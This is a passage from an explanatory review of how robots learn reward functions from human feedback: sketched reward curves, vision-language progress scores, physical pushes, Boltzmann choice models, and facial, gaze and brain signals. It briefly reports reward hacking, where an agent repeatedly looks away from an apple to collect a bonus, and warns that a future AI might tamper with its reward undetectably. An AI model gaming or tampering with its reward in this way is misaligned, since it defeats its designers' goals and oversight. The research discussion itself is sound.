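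Rahtz and colleagues programmed part of the goal directly instead of conveying it through the curves, because a system rewarded only for being close to apples would walk up to one and stand there. The system earned a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern was supposed to mean that the player had reached an apple and eaten it, making it disappear. But the system found that it could also earn the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the apple left its view, then looking back and repeating. Better sketches would not have removed this loophole, because it was in the rule the researchers had programmed.

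### Tasks that are hard to sketch

Sketching works when people can compare two moments of a task and reliably say which is further along. Cabi and colleagues describe two kinds of task where this is hard. In cyclic tasks such as walking, the robot keeps returning to the same posture, so people have no steadily rising curve to draw. In tasks where the right speed varies, two frames can look alike even though the robot is moving too fast in one of them.

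Tasks with several stages are also difficult. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that an annotator must either draw a separate curve for each stage, as their annotators did for each apple, or remember everything that has happened so far and draw one curve for the whole task. The reward model has a similar problem if it receives only one frame at a time, because an empty patch of floor looks the same whether or not the player has just eaten an apple there.

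Learning about dangers in this way also requires warning signs. Near a cliff, the contractor can lower the curve before the player falls. But if a robot is holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the change from safe to broken is almost instant, and there may be no frame that shows the danger before the accident begins. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups in some cases. They also assume that people can recognise an unsafe situation, and warn that a future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways that people cannot detect, in which case an annotator would draw a high curve under the tampering.

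Rahtz and colleagues describe the contractors' work of drawing and exploring as extremely monotonous. In one round of feedback, the delay in the interface also gave people mild motion sickness.

### Progress scores from vision-language models

By 2026, most research on progress rewards for robots had moved from hand-drawn curves to automatic scoring. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), cites only Cabi and colleagues for drawn curves. Many of the newer methods use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *TOPReward* (2026) needs no extra training for each task. Its score is the probability that an existing model gives to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. The models in *Large Reward Models* (2026) are trained to estimate progress, compare two moments and detect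 success, using the order of frames in recorded episodes as a guide to which moment is better.

Elapsed time is an easy stand-in for progress because every video already has time stamps, but Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven. One robot may spend ten seconds carefully lining up a plug without moving visibly closer to the goal, and another may spend the same time undoing its earlier work. A score based on elapsed time rises in both cases, whereas an annotator could draw a flat line for the first robot and a falling line for the second.

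Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to watch a whole episode and score it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. Learned progress scores led to much faster learning than learned judgements of success or failure, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. They also considered five levels easier for people to label consistently. Cabi and colleagues had found it difficult to get consistent heights for their curves.

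Most existing robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of them. For example, they kept the video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to one that the video satisfied only partly or not at all. They also cut successful videos short. Other AI models wrote and checked these examples. The training set of about 45,000 episodes also included real successes and failures that people had scored.

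On a test set of 2,831 episodes, the larger of the two RoboReward models was off by an average of 0.665 of a level, the smallest error among 22 models. The newest of the other models dated from December 2025. One person checked each test label, but the checking screen also showed an AI model's reasons for accepting the label, which may have made the checkers more likely to agree.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm, with 20 test attempts for each result. For moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the original policy succeeded 5% of the time. Training with RoboReward raised this to 50%, and training with a person's judgement of success raised it to 75%. For opening a drawer, the figures were 10%, 80% and 90%. Training with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, led to much lower success rates of 10% and 45%. In one case, Gemini gave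 the top score to an attempt that had left the drawer closed, and when asked to describe the video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. A policy could exploit a false high score like this one, just as it could exploit the delusions in the early sketch-trained models.

A score for a whole episode also doesn't show which part went well. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tested RoboReward on a simulated task of opening a microwave. RoboReward did better than a plain signal of success or failure, but worse than all the methods that gave a reward at every step, as a sketched curve does.

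People still supply some of that detail, though often with labels instead of curves. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,156 robot episodes annotated with the start and end of each stage and each error, such as dropping an object. A formula then produces a curve that rises steadily within a stage, falls during an error, and afterwards climbs again towards the end of the stage. The curve never falls faster than it was rising before the error. If progress had been growing by 0.002 per frame and had reached 0.40, an error lasting 50 frames would lower it to 0.30. The drop would be the same whether the robot had fumbled a medicine bottle or dropped it on the floor, although an annotator drawing the curve with a mouse could score the two errors differently.

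Zhang and colleagues note that people can judge things that are hard to infer from time alone, such as whether a grasp is stable or a contact is acceptable, but that dense labelling by hand is expensive and subjective. Hand-drawn curves could still be useful for these judgements. A few sketches could be enough where an automatic score is wrong, as they were when Cabi and colleagues repaired their reward models.

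People may also object to how a robot does a task, even when it succeeds. RoboReward's scoring guide is based only on the final state. If an arm carries a full cup of coffee over an open laptop and sets it down safely, the episode earns a 5 unless the instruction mentioned the laptop. The laptop's owner could draw a sharp dip in the reward curve when the cup passes over the keyboard. The dip would show exactly when she objected but, like a push on the arm, it wouldn't show why.

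## One mathematical model for pushes, gestures and drawings

For a long time, engineers designed robot arms that learned nothing from a push. The usual method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which keeps people safe, and returns to the path when they let go. If that path carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, the owner has to hold the arm away the whole time. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the reward function.

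### From a push to new weights

A push happens at one moment, but the reward depends on the whole path. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore estimate which path the person wants by bending the planned one:

bent path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × U

U is the force of the push at the moment it occurs and zero at all other times, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force over neighbouring points. Without it, only the point the person pushed would move, leaving a spike in the path. *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the work, uses a matrix that links each point to the ones before and after it and keeps both ends fixed. With this matrix, a push that moves the middle point of a five-point path by 10 cm moves its two neighbours by 5 cm each.

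The robot compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

Here α is a learning rate. Suppose the bent path is 20 cm further from the laptop in total, and 10 cm further from the table edge. If α is 1 and the distances are in metres, the weight on the laptop rises by 0.2 and the weight on the edge by 0.1. The robot then replans the rest of its movement, even if the person has already let go. The rule changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature changed, whether or not the person cared about that feature.

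Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a real robot arm. The arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: tilting the cup, lifting it too high or taking it over a laptop. Each person corrected every mistake twice with the arm learning from their pushes, and twice with it only giving way and then returning to its original path. When the arm learned, people pushed less hard and for less time, and its path came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on average, against 1.7 when it didn't learn. But they found it no more predictable when it learned. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to switch into another mode.

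The algorithm had only two features to consider in each task, the speed of the arm and the feature that was wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues also chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can communicate an assigned goal with less pushing, but not how well the robot would learn a goal they chose themselves.

With more features, people teach the robot things by accident. Someone who pushes an arm down towards the table can easily tilt the cup as well. *Physical Interaction as Communication* tests a rule that changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Twelve people corrected a robot under this rule and the original one. When both the height and the tilt of the cup needed correcting, the new rule learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the new rule did better on the cup's tilt but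 worse on its height. In the example above, the new rule would change only the laptop's weight, which is an improvement only if the owner was thinking of the laptop.

### Every signal as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating a push, like any other signal, as a choice from the set of signals the person could have given. They assumed that she tends to choose a signal that leads to behaviour she likes. To apply this model to a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify the choice set, C, which contains the person's alternatives, and the grounding, ψ, which maps each alternative to a robot trajectory. The grounding is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a gesture or a sentence.

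The probability that a person with reward function r chooses the signal c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every alternative c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann formula. The number β, the rationality parameter, expresses how reliably people choose what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model from the introduction. Jeon and colleagues justify it by supposing that people settle for an option that is good enough. If all the designer knows is how far people fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that adds no further assumption, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

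The robot starts with a belief about each possible reward function, meaning a probability that it is the person's own. After a signal, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new belief in r ∝ P(c | r) × old belief in r

A comparison is the simplest case. The choice set is the two clips the person watches, and each clip stands for itself. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a grid that has a rug in it. If a person who never errs prefers the path around the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that favours going over it. The robot learns nothing about the goal from her answer, because both paths reach it.

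For a correction, the choice set contains every push the person could have made at that moment, and the grounding maps each push to a bent path, using the method of Bajcsy and colleagues. If the person moves the arm 20 cm when they could have moved it 40 cm, the robot gets evidence about how far is enough. If the designer instead assumed that the person was choosing only between the old path and the new one, the same push would show only that the new path was better.

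Jeon and colleagues treat switching the robot off as a choice between two trajectories, one in which the robot carries on as planned and one in which it stays where it is from that moment. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) model an emergency stop with a larger choice set, which includes every moment when the person could have stopped the robot. The difference matters if the person was looking at her phone and pressed the button late. With two options, the robot infers only that stopping was better than continuing, but with the larger set it also infers that the steps it took before she looked up were worth taking.

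When people approve or disapprove of what a robot does, they tend to judge it against what they expected, as Knox and Stone suspected of their trainers. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground approval in what the robot did and disapproval in what the person had expected it to do, which the robot may never observe.

Drawings fit the same scheme. A reward sketch would be a choice among all the curves the annotator could have drawn. A line around the rug on a floor plan could stand for all the paths that stay outside it, as the words "Avoid the rug" do for Jeon and colleagues. A robot that never moves also stays outside the line. But the person could have switched the robot off if she had wanted it to stay still, so a robot that considers her alternatives can infer that she probably wants it to move.

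### A wave at a robot

Jeon and colleagues give no example with a gesture, so the following application of their formula to a wave is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative. A robot is about to cross a rug when a person waves at it. The designer has grounded a wave as "take the detour" and the absence of one as "go straight across". The robot considers two reward functions equally likely:

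| | Detour | Straight across |
|---|---|---|
| She cares about the rug | 0 | −2 |
| She only dislikes delay | −1 | 0 |

With β = 1, someone who cares about the rug would choose the detour with probability e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.88. Someone who only dislikes delay would choose it with probability e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27. The robot's belief that she cares about the rug therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

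If she meant "carry on", the grounding is wrong. The same calculation with "straight across" as her choice gives 0.14, so the robot has moved its belief in the wrong direction, and each further wave will make the error worse. The designer can reduce this error by making the grounding uncertain. If the robot treats the wave as four times as likely to come from someone who wants a detour as from someone who wants it to carry on, its belief rises only to 0.67. If it treats both meanings as equally likely, its belief stays at 0.5, and it would do better to stop and ask.

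The choice set can be wrong even when the robot interprets the wave correctly. Suppose a low table blocks the straight route, and she can see it but the robot can't. Her real choice was between sending the robot round and letting it get stuck. If getting stuck is worth −3 under both reward functions, the correct belief is only 0.52, because she would almost certainly have waved under either one. The robot still computes 0.77, because it calculates as if she had turned down a clear path across the rug.

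*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. It sorted the errors into five classes, by how the real and assumed choice sets overlapped and by whether the person really had the best option. In every class, the robot typically learned a slightly different reward but behaved just as well. But in one class a few errors were disastrous, and the average loss was about nine times that of the next worst class. In these cases, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumed she could have taken any of several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she liked long routes and lava when she disliked both.

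Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because leaving out options the person had did more harm on average than adding ones they didn't have. Some errors are easy to detect. If a person does something outside the robot's choice set, that set must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour. These findings come from simulations with mostly random choice sets, so they give little idea of how often real people's options differ from what a designer assumes.

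### How far to trust the signal

The value of β determines how much the robot learns from each signal. With β = 0.2, one wave raises its belief that she cares about the rug only to 0.57, and four waves raise it to 0.76. With β = 5, a single wave raises it to 0.99, so if she waved by mistake, the robot is now almost certain of something false.

Many researchers have set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating people's reliability led to much worse rewards, while underestimating it did little harm. They also prove that if a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If she never errs, her true reward remains among the best explanations at any β.

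They estimated β separately for each kind of feedback by giving people a known goal, asking for feedback that served it, and finding the β that best fitted the answers. Their user study had seven participants and used a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrations hard, while comparisons were easy. Estimating β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

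For gestures, this would mean asking someone to wave a robot round an obstacle that she can see it has to avoid, and counting how often her wave is clear. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to get a person to adopt a known goal. Fitting β also treats all mistakes as random noise. In their simulations, fitting β helped with shortsighted people, who give too much weight to immediate rewards, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

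### When the robot lacks the right feature

The robot in the example can also learn the wrong thing when its grounding, choice set and β are all right. Suppose the person doesn't mind about the rug but wants the robot to avoid a dog asleep on it, and the robot's reward functions contain no feature for dogs. The calculation still gives 0.77 for the rug, because no other reward function it has favours a detour. If the dog is lying on the bare floor the next day, the robot drives close to it.

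Several signals together can reveal the problem. On Monday, when the dog is on the rug, she waves the robot round, but on Tuesday, when the dog is elsewhere, she lets the robot cross. Neither reward function explains both choices well, and the best-fitting β under either is exactly 0, so to the robot she seems to wave at random. A robot that notices this can stop learning from her waves, which is safer than learning something false. But it cannot tell from a low β whether she is careless or whether it lacks a feature. On the second possibility, where no reward function available to the robot matches the person's own, Freedman and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Bobu and others.

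A person can also supply the missing feature. The person in the example could lead the robot away from the dog, as in Bobu and colleagues' feature traces. The robot would then have a feature for closeness to the dog, and could learn its weight from later waves or pushes. But she first has to realise that the robot lacks this feature.

A more recent approach uses words for this step. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that demonstrations are good for learning how much each feature matters but poor for learning which features matter. Its method, FLEX, gives a person's spoken or written correction to a language model, which can add, widen or remove features in the robot's list. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds the distance to the laptop, widens this to electronic devices in general and removes a bowl-related feature that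 no longer matters. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

The experiments compared FLEX with an earlier method that can only add features. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best, the earlier method scored 1.00 in a grid world when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX did better overall. But widening "laptop" to "electronic devices" relies on a guess about what most people would want. The owner may not care about an old calculator, and her correction did not refer to one.

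A robot that is unsure can ask a question, usually the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. For the wave, it could show the person two routes and ask which she prefers, or ask whether the straight route was open to her. But the calculation only covers possibilities that the robot already represents. However many questions it asks about the rug and the delay, it won't find out about the dog unless it asks an open question that she can answer in her own words.

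### Combining several kinds of feedback

Because every kind of signal produces a probability of the same form, a robot can combine different kinds of signal by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. Suppose the person waves and later picks a video of the detour over one of the straight route. If β is 2 for comparisons, the robot's belief that she cares about the rug rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

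Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, and often they aren't. Three waves within two seconds are probably one message, but if the robot counts them as three, its belief jumps to 0.97. *Physical Interaction as Communication* makes the same assumption about successive pushes and notes that later work has dropped it.

Jeon and colleagues give a fuller example with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first writes a reward function that works well in two test scenes. Many other reward functions would produce the same behaviour there, and some of them take the arm too close to the person elsewhere. A person then improves one path and answers one comparison. All the remaining reward functions give the right path in four scenes, including two the designer had not used. This was a single constructed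 case in which every answer was correct.

They also point out that a person's choice between kinds of feedback is informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have pushed it, the robot was probably about to do something that a push would not have fixed. This inference depends on another choice set, the kinds of feedback available to her, and it could be wrong if she chose the switch only because it was closer to her hand.

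Researchers disagree about which kind of feedback to ask for first. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. But the simulated people never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when people were unreliable, even if they were equally unreliable at both. A person giving a demonstration has a huge number of options, most of which reveal little about the reward, and an unreliable person often chooses one of those. A well-chosen comparison leaves them out. This is a good reason to start with comparisons when people have unsteady hands or an awkward control stick.

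*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in Jeon and colleagues' terms, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of single features. Ratings fit the formula awkwardly because the grounding maps every rating of a clip to that same clip. By the formula alone, a high rating would be as likely as a low one, whatever the person wanted, so the rating's value has to enter the calculation in some other way.

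In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a 2025 overview of his group's work, Bıyık describes how the group combined ratings with comparisons to learn how people using a real lower-body exoskeleton preferred to walk. In other work, people commented in words on a single movement instead of comparing two, which made teaching almost twice as fast because they had less to watch. The group also draws information from moments when a person could have stepped in but didn't. Bıyık wants future robots to learn from signals such as gestures and eye gaze, but the results he reports for combined feedback involve ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and language.

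### Whether a reward over trajectories can hold a value

A reward function can contain some of the consequences of a value. If one of its features is closeness to fragile things that belong to other people, a high weight on it will steer the robot around a guest's phone as well as the owner's laptop. The robot would then act on her value wherever the feature applies, but would have no record of why the feature mattered.

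But in a weighted sum, a large enough penalty for delay can outweigh any finite penalty for crossing the rug. If crossing has a penalty of 2 and each minute of delay has a penalty of 1, the robot will cross as soon as the detour takes more than two minutes. This suits someone who dislikes cleaning, but not someone who prays on the rug and holds that no machine should ever drive over it. A programmer could raise the penalty to 2,000 or forbid crossing outright, but the robot could hardly learn to do so from a wave. With β = 1 and no penalty for the detour, a person who gives crossing a penalty of 4 would wave with probability 0.98, and a person who gives it 2,000 would practically always wave, so one wave is almost equally good evidence for both. To tell them apart, the robot would have to see what they do when the detour has a very large penalty, and such situations are rare, as Gabriel observed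 of emergencies.

People also act against their values. Someone in a hurry may let the robot cross her prayer rug and regret it that evening. The formula can treat this as evidence that she doesn't much mind the crossing, or as a random mistake, but it has no category for a deliberate choice she now thinks was wrong. If her son waves the robot across the same rug, the robot also has to decide whose reward function it is learning. Jeon and colleagues leave open how to combine several people's wishes fairly.

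## Reading reactions that people do not intend as feedback, 2020 to 2026

In the formula that Jeon and colleagues proposed, a person chooses every signal because of what the robot will do in response. A wince when a robot knocks over a glass is hard to fit into this formula, because the person did not pick it from a set of alternatives and no designer can list in advance what it stands for. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, therefore learned the grounding (what a reaction stands for) from examples. As far as Cui and colleagues knew, theirs was the first system to learn from people who had not been told to teach or even to react.

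### Two stages and a paid driving game

In the first stage of EMPATHIC, people watch a program perform a task whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns which reactions go with which rewards. In the second stage, a person watches a program perform a task whose rewards are unknown, and the network estimates them from the person's reactions. The network receives only the reactions as input, so that it can in principle be used on other tasks.

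The first stage used a game called Robotaxi, in which a small yellow bus drives around an 8 × 8 grid. Picking up a passenger scored +6, hitting a roadblock −1 and hitting a parked car −5. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three sessions. Cui and colleagues tied the participants' pay to the score so that they would care about it. Each participant began with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each session, and then gained or lost chips depending on what the taxi had earned. They had also driven the taxi once themselves, so they knew the rules.

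Cui and colleagues deliberately made the taxi drive badly. After each pickup or collision, a random choice determined whether it headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step there was a 10% chance of a new random choice. The researchers hoped that sudden changes of plan would provoke reactions. They told participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research.

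### From a face to a ranking of rewards

A face-tracking program called OpenFace measured each viewer's head position and individual facial movements, such as raising an eyebrow, 30 times a second. Nods and head shakes are rhythmic, so Cui and colleagues also calculated how fast the head moved back and forth. They then merged neighbouring video frames, keeping the strongest value of each measurement, and gave the network a short window of merged frames.

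Two of the researchers marked smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls by hand, without seeing the game, to decide how long the window should be. Reactions tended to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, since people could often see a collision coming. But the window that worked best in tests started at the event.

Frowns tended to come about a second and a half after bad events, and nods came about as long after good ones. Smiles were common but were not strongly associated with either kind of event. A fixed table that counts every happy face as +1, like the one Arakawa and colleagues used, would have scored many of these smiles wrongly.

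For each event, the network estimates from the face how likely it is that the event scored +6, −1 or −5. The program knows which object the taxi hit but not what that was worth to the viewer. Three objects and three rewards give six possible rankings. If m is a ranking, q the event and x the reaction, the program updates its belief in each ranking with

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network gives a probability of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. The program started with a belief of 0.17 in each of the six rankings. Its belief rises to 0.25 in each of the two rankings where a roadblock is worth −5. It falls to 0.15 in each of the two where a roadblock is worth −1, and to 0.10 in each of the two where it is worth +6. The program updates its beliefs in the same way after each further collision or pickup, so many weak hints can add up to a fairly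 confident ranking.

### How well the faces worked

The six authors first tried the task themselves. Each watched part of one session from every participant, with the face visible but the game's objects hidden behind coloured masks, and guessed how the three objects ranked. Their guesses were scored by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guessing. The six averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. One scored −0.18, and the best, at 0.57, was the only one significantly above chance after a correction for testing six people.

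The network did better than chance on sessions that Cui and colleagues had kept out of its training (p = 0.0024). It tended to fail on the participants the human judges had found hard to read. All the test sessions came from the same 17 people as the training sessions, so this result doesn't show that the network would work on new people.

The network also had help with timing, because it judged a face only when the taxi had hit or collected something. Cui and colleagues tried to train networks to predict whether each move was good, but these did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspected this was because the face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the quality of the move can change completely.

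In the live test, ten new people watched a taxi that updated its ranking and changed its driving as they reacted. In nine of ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best driving, though it became nearly certain of them in only three. Because of the pandemic, the viewers were the researchers' friends, who watched at home without pay or a practice drive.

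The last test applied the network to a different task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort objects, earning $2 when it dropped a can into the recycling bin and losing $1 when it dropped in anything else. Arm movements are slower than collisions, so Cui and colleagues averaged the network's "positivity" estimates over each whole episode. When they also averaged across viewers, the resulting ranking of the eight recorded movements had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). Rankings from single viewers varied widely, which is a limitation for home robots because they usually have only one or two people to watch.

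Paying the viewers made it possible to check the answers, but it also determined what they wanted. A viewer who found it funny when the taxi rammed a parked car still lost $5 each time. The experiment therefore recovered an interest the researchers had created, not a preference the viewers already had, let alone a personal value. The friends in the live sessions had no money at stake, but Cui and colleagues still scored the taxi by the original rewards. If a friend had enjoyed the crashes and the taxi had learned this, the session would have counted as a failure.

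### Mistakes that leave no trace on the face

A system cannot detect its mistakes from people's faces if people notice the mistakes but show no reaction. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 40 people held 240 conversations with a robot about recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each reply, participants pressed a button to indicate whether the robot's last utterance was a mistake. They marked mistakes in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

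None of the networks the researchers trained could predict these button presses from the face. Given one exchange with a mistake and one without, the best network would have picked out the mistake 48% of the time. The same general design reached 78% on short internet clips of people who looked either plainly confused or neutral, so the software could detect confusion when a face showed it.

Seventeen people then watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and judged whether the robot had made a mistake. They were right 56% of the time, while answering "no mistake" every time would have been right for 14 of the 20, or 70%. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. They add that the button may have given participants less reason to frown, and that the robot never responded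 to frowns.

Reactions to more dramatic failures are easier to detect. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed 25 people videos of people and robots failing, such as a robot falling over while playing soccer, and videos in which nothing went wrong. A camera on a neckband filmed each viewer's chin and cheeks from below, and software reconstructed the rest of the face. The system correctly told failure from no failure 65.8% of the time for viewers it had not been trained on. Accuracy was 60.6% with an ordinary webcam, and always answering "no failure" would have been correct about 58% of the time. The viewers had no stake in the outcome, and detecting a failure is much easier than ranking how bad it was.

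The same look can also mean different things as an interaction goes on. *REACT* (2024), a pair of datasets of people's reactions to robots, gives early evidence of this and reports that interpreting a reaction may require knowing what happened earlier between the person and the robot. EMPATHIC includes only the few seconds of that history within its window.

### Faces and gaze as rewards for language models

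Chatbots can learn from facial expressions in recordings of other conversations, without filming their own users. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used 1,656 video calls between people, each about half an hour long. After each call, the speakers had rated how positive or negative they felt overall. The researchers trained a reward model to score each utterance from its text alone. They trained the scores to add up to the final rating for the whole conversation, and each score to be close to 1 if the listener's face had looked positive in response and close to 0 otherwise. They then used the reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model.

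Three hundred crowd workers judged the resulting replies on eight qualities. They found 44% of replies positive when the model was trained on both facial expressions and the final rating, compared with 27% for the original Llama 2. The model trained only on facial expressions scored lower on average than the original on five of the eight qualities, and the one trained only on the final rating scored lower on all eight. Facial expressions helped identify which moments of a conversation led to the rating, but were a poor training goal on their own. These figures come from a single training run for each method.

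The goal was also narrow, because it was only to make the listener feel good. A friend who points out a mistake in someone's tax return may get a frown, even though the remark is useful. The overall rating at the end could correct for this if the listener had come to appreciate the remark by then, but a listener who was still annoyed would penalize it twice, first with the frown and then with the rating.

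In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added eye-tracking features to reward models that predict which of two answers people prefer, and reported significantly higher accuracy on established datasets. Other models generated the eye-tracking data, so the features represent how a reader would probably look at the text, not how the people whose preferences were being predicted actually reacted.

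### Signals from the brain

A face can stay still while its owner notices a mistake, and some people cannot easily move their faces at all. Brain signals might help in both cases. When someone perceives an error, electrodes on the scalp can record a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a network to recognise this response and calculated a reward from it:

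reward = 1 − estimated probability that the person perceived an error

Kim added this to programmed rewards and used the total to train a simulated arm to carry a can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 54% when a hand-designed reward also scored how closely it followed an ideal path, and in none when it received only rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Kim calls the 39% and 54% results comparable. The 15-percentage-point gap is considerable, but the results varied so much between runs that its true size is unclear.

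The brain signals came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot make unexpected movements. While the arm learned, Kim replayed these recordings as if they were live. For most people, the network classified 70–90% of the signals correctly. The experiment is good evidence that an arm can learn from a noisy error signal, but it can't show that any of the 12 would have liked the route the arm learned, since they never saw it.

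An error signal also depends on what a person expects. If an owner is used to seeing the robot carry coffee over her laptop, the path may no longer surprise her, even though she still dislikes it. The first time the robot takes a longer route around the laptop, she might well be both surprised and pleased.

A slower signal comes from blood flow. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded it with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain. The headband tolerates movement better than electrodes do, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm and two games, with the watched programs failing on purpose some of the time. Networks trained on data from the whole group could tell good behaviour from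 bad with an average F1 score of about 0.67, against 0.50 for guessing. (The F1 score combines how many bad moments a system finds with how many of its alarms are right.)

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward, as Kim had done, made little or no difference. Learning improved most when the signal changed the arm's Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The recordings helped only early in training, while the arm succeeded in no more than about a fifth of its attempts. The gain shrank when the researchers deliberately scrambled some of the decoded signals, which suggests that it came from the brain data. The study did not test any other kind of human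 feedback, so it is unclear whether a few button presses would have worked as well.

In both fNIRS studies, the labels came from programs that performed the task nearly perfectly. If the robot's action was close to the program's, the label was "good". Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the person watching may have disagreed. Someone who preferred a slower, gentler movement would have added noise to the training data, even though researchers usually collect human feedback to learn such preferences.

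### Can a face reveal a state of mind?

Much software for reading faces is based on the idea that each basic emotion has its own expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how reliably a facial movement accompanies an emotion, whether it appears only with that emotion, and whether the link holds across different groups of people.

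Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies a great deal across cultures, across situations, and even between people in the same situation. Angry people often don't scowl, and a scowl may instead mean that someone is concentrating or confused. They concluded that software can measure facial movements but cannot reliably infer what someone feels from those movements alone.

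Some earlier evidence for universal expressions came from experiments in which people matched photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. According to the review, people agree more when they are given such a list than when they have to find their own words. Studies in small, remote societies also weakened the case. On the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea, for example, many people saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants usually call fearful.

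Supporters of facial feedback can reply that a robot doesn't need to identify what anyone feels. EMPATHIC predicts a reward from facial movements without classifying a face as happy or afraid. If people in some group smile when they lose money, the network can learn that from their data. This is a good answer to objections about the names of emotions, and it also explains how EMPATHIC could handle smiles that meant nothing in particular.

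The reply also answers the objection about differences between people, provided that the robot can learn from the person in front of it. Cui and colleagues expected that fitting the mapping to particular users would improve it, although they did not test this. Two later projects did:

| Signal | Tested on new people | With some of the person's own data | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neckband camera (Parreira and colleagues) | 66% correct | 85% correct | 58% correct |
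| Webcam (Parreira and colleagues) | 61% correct | 79% correct | 58% correct |
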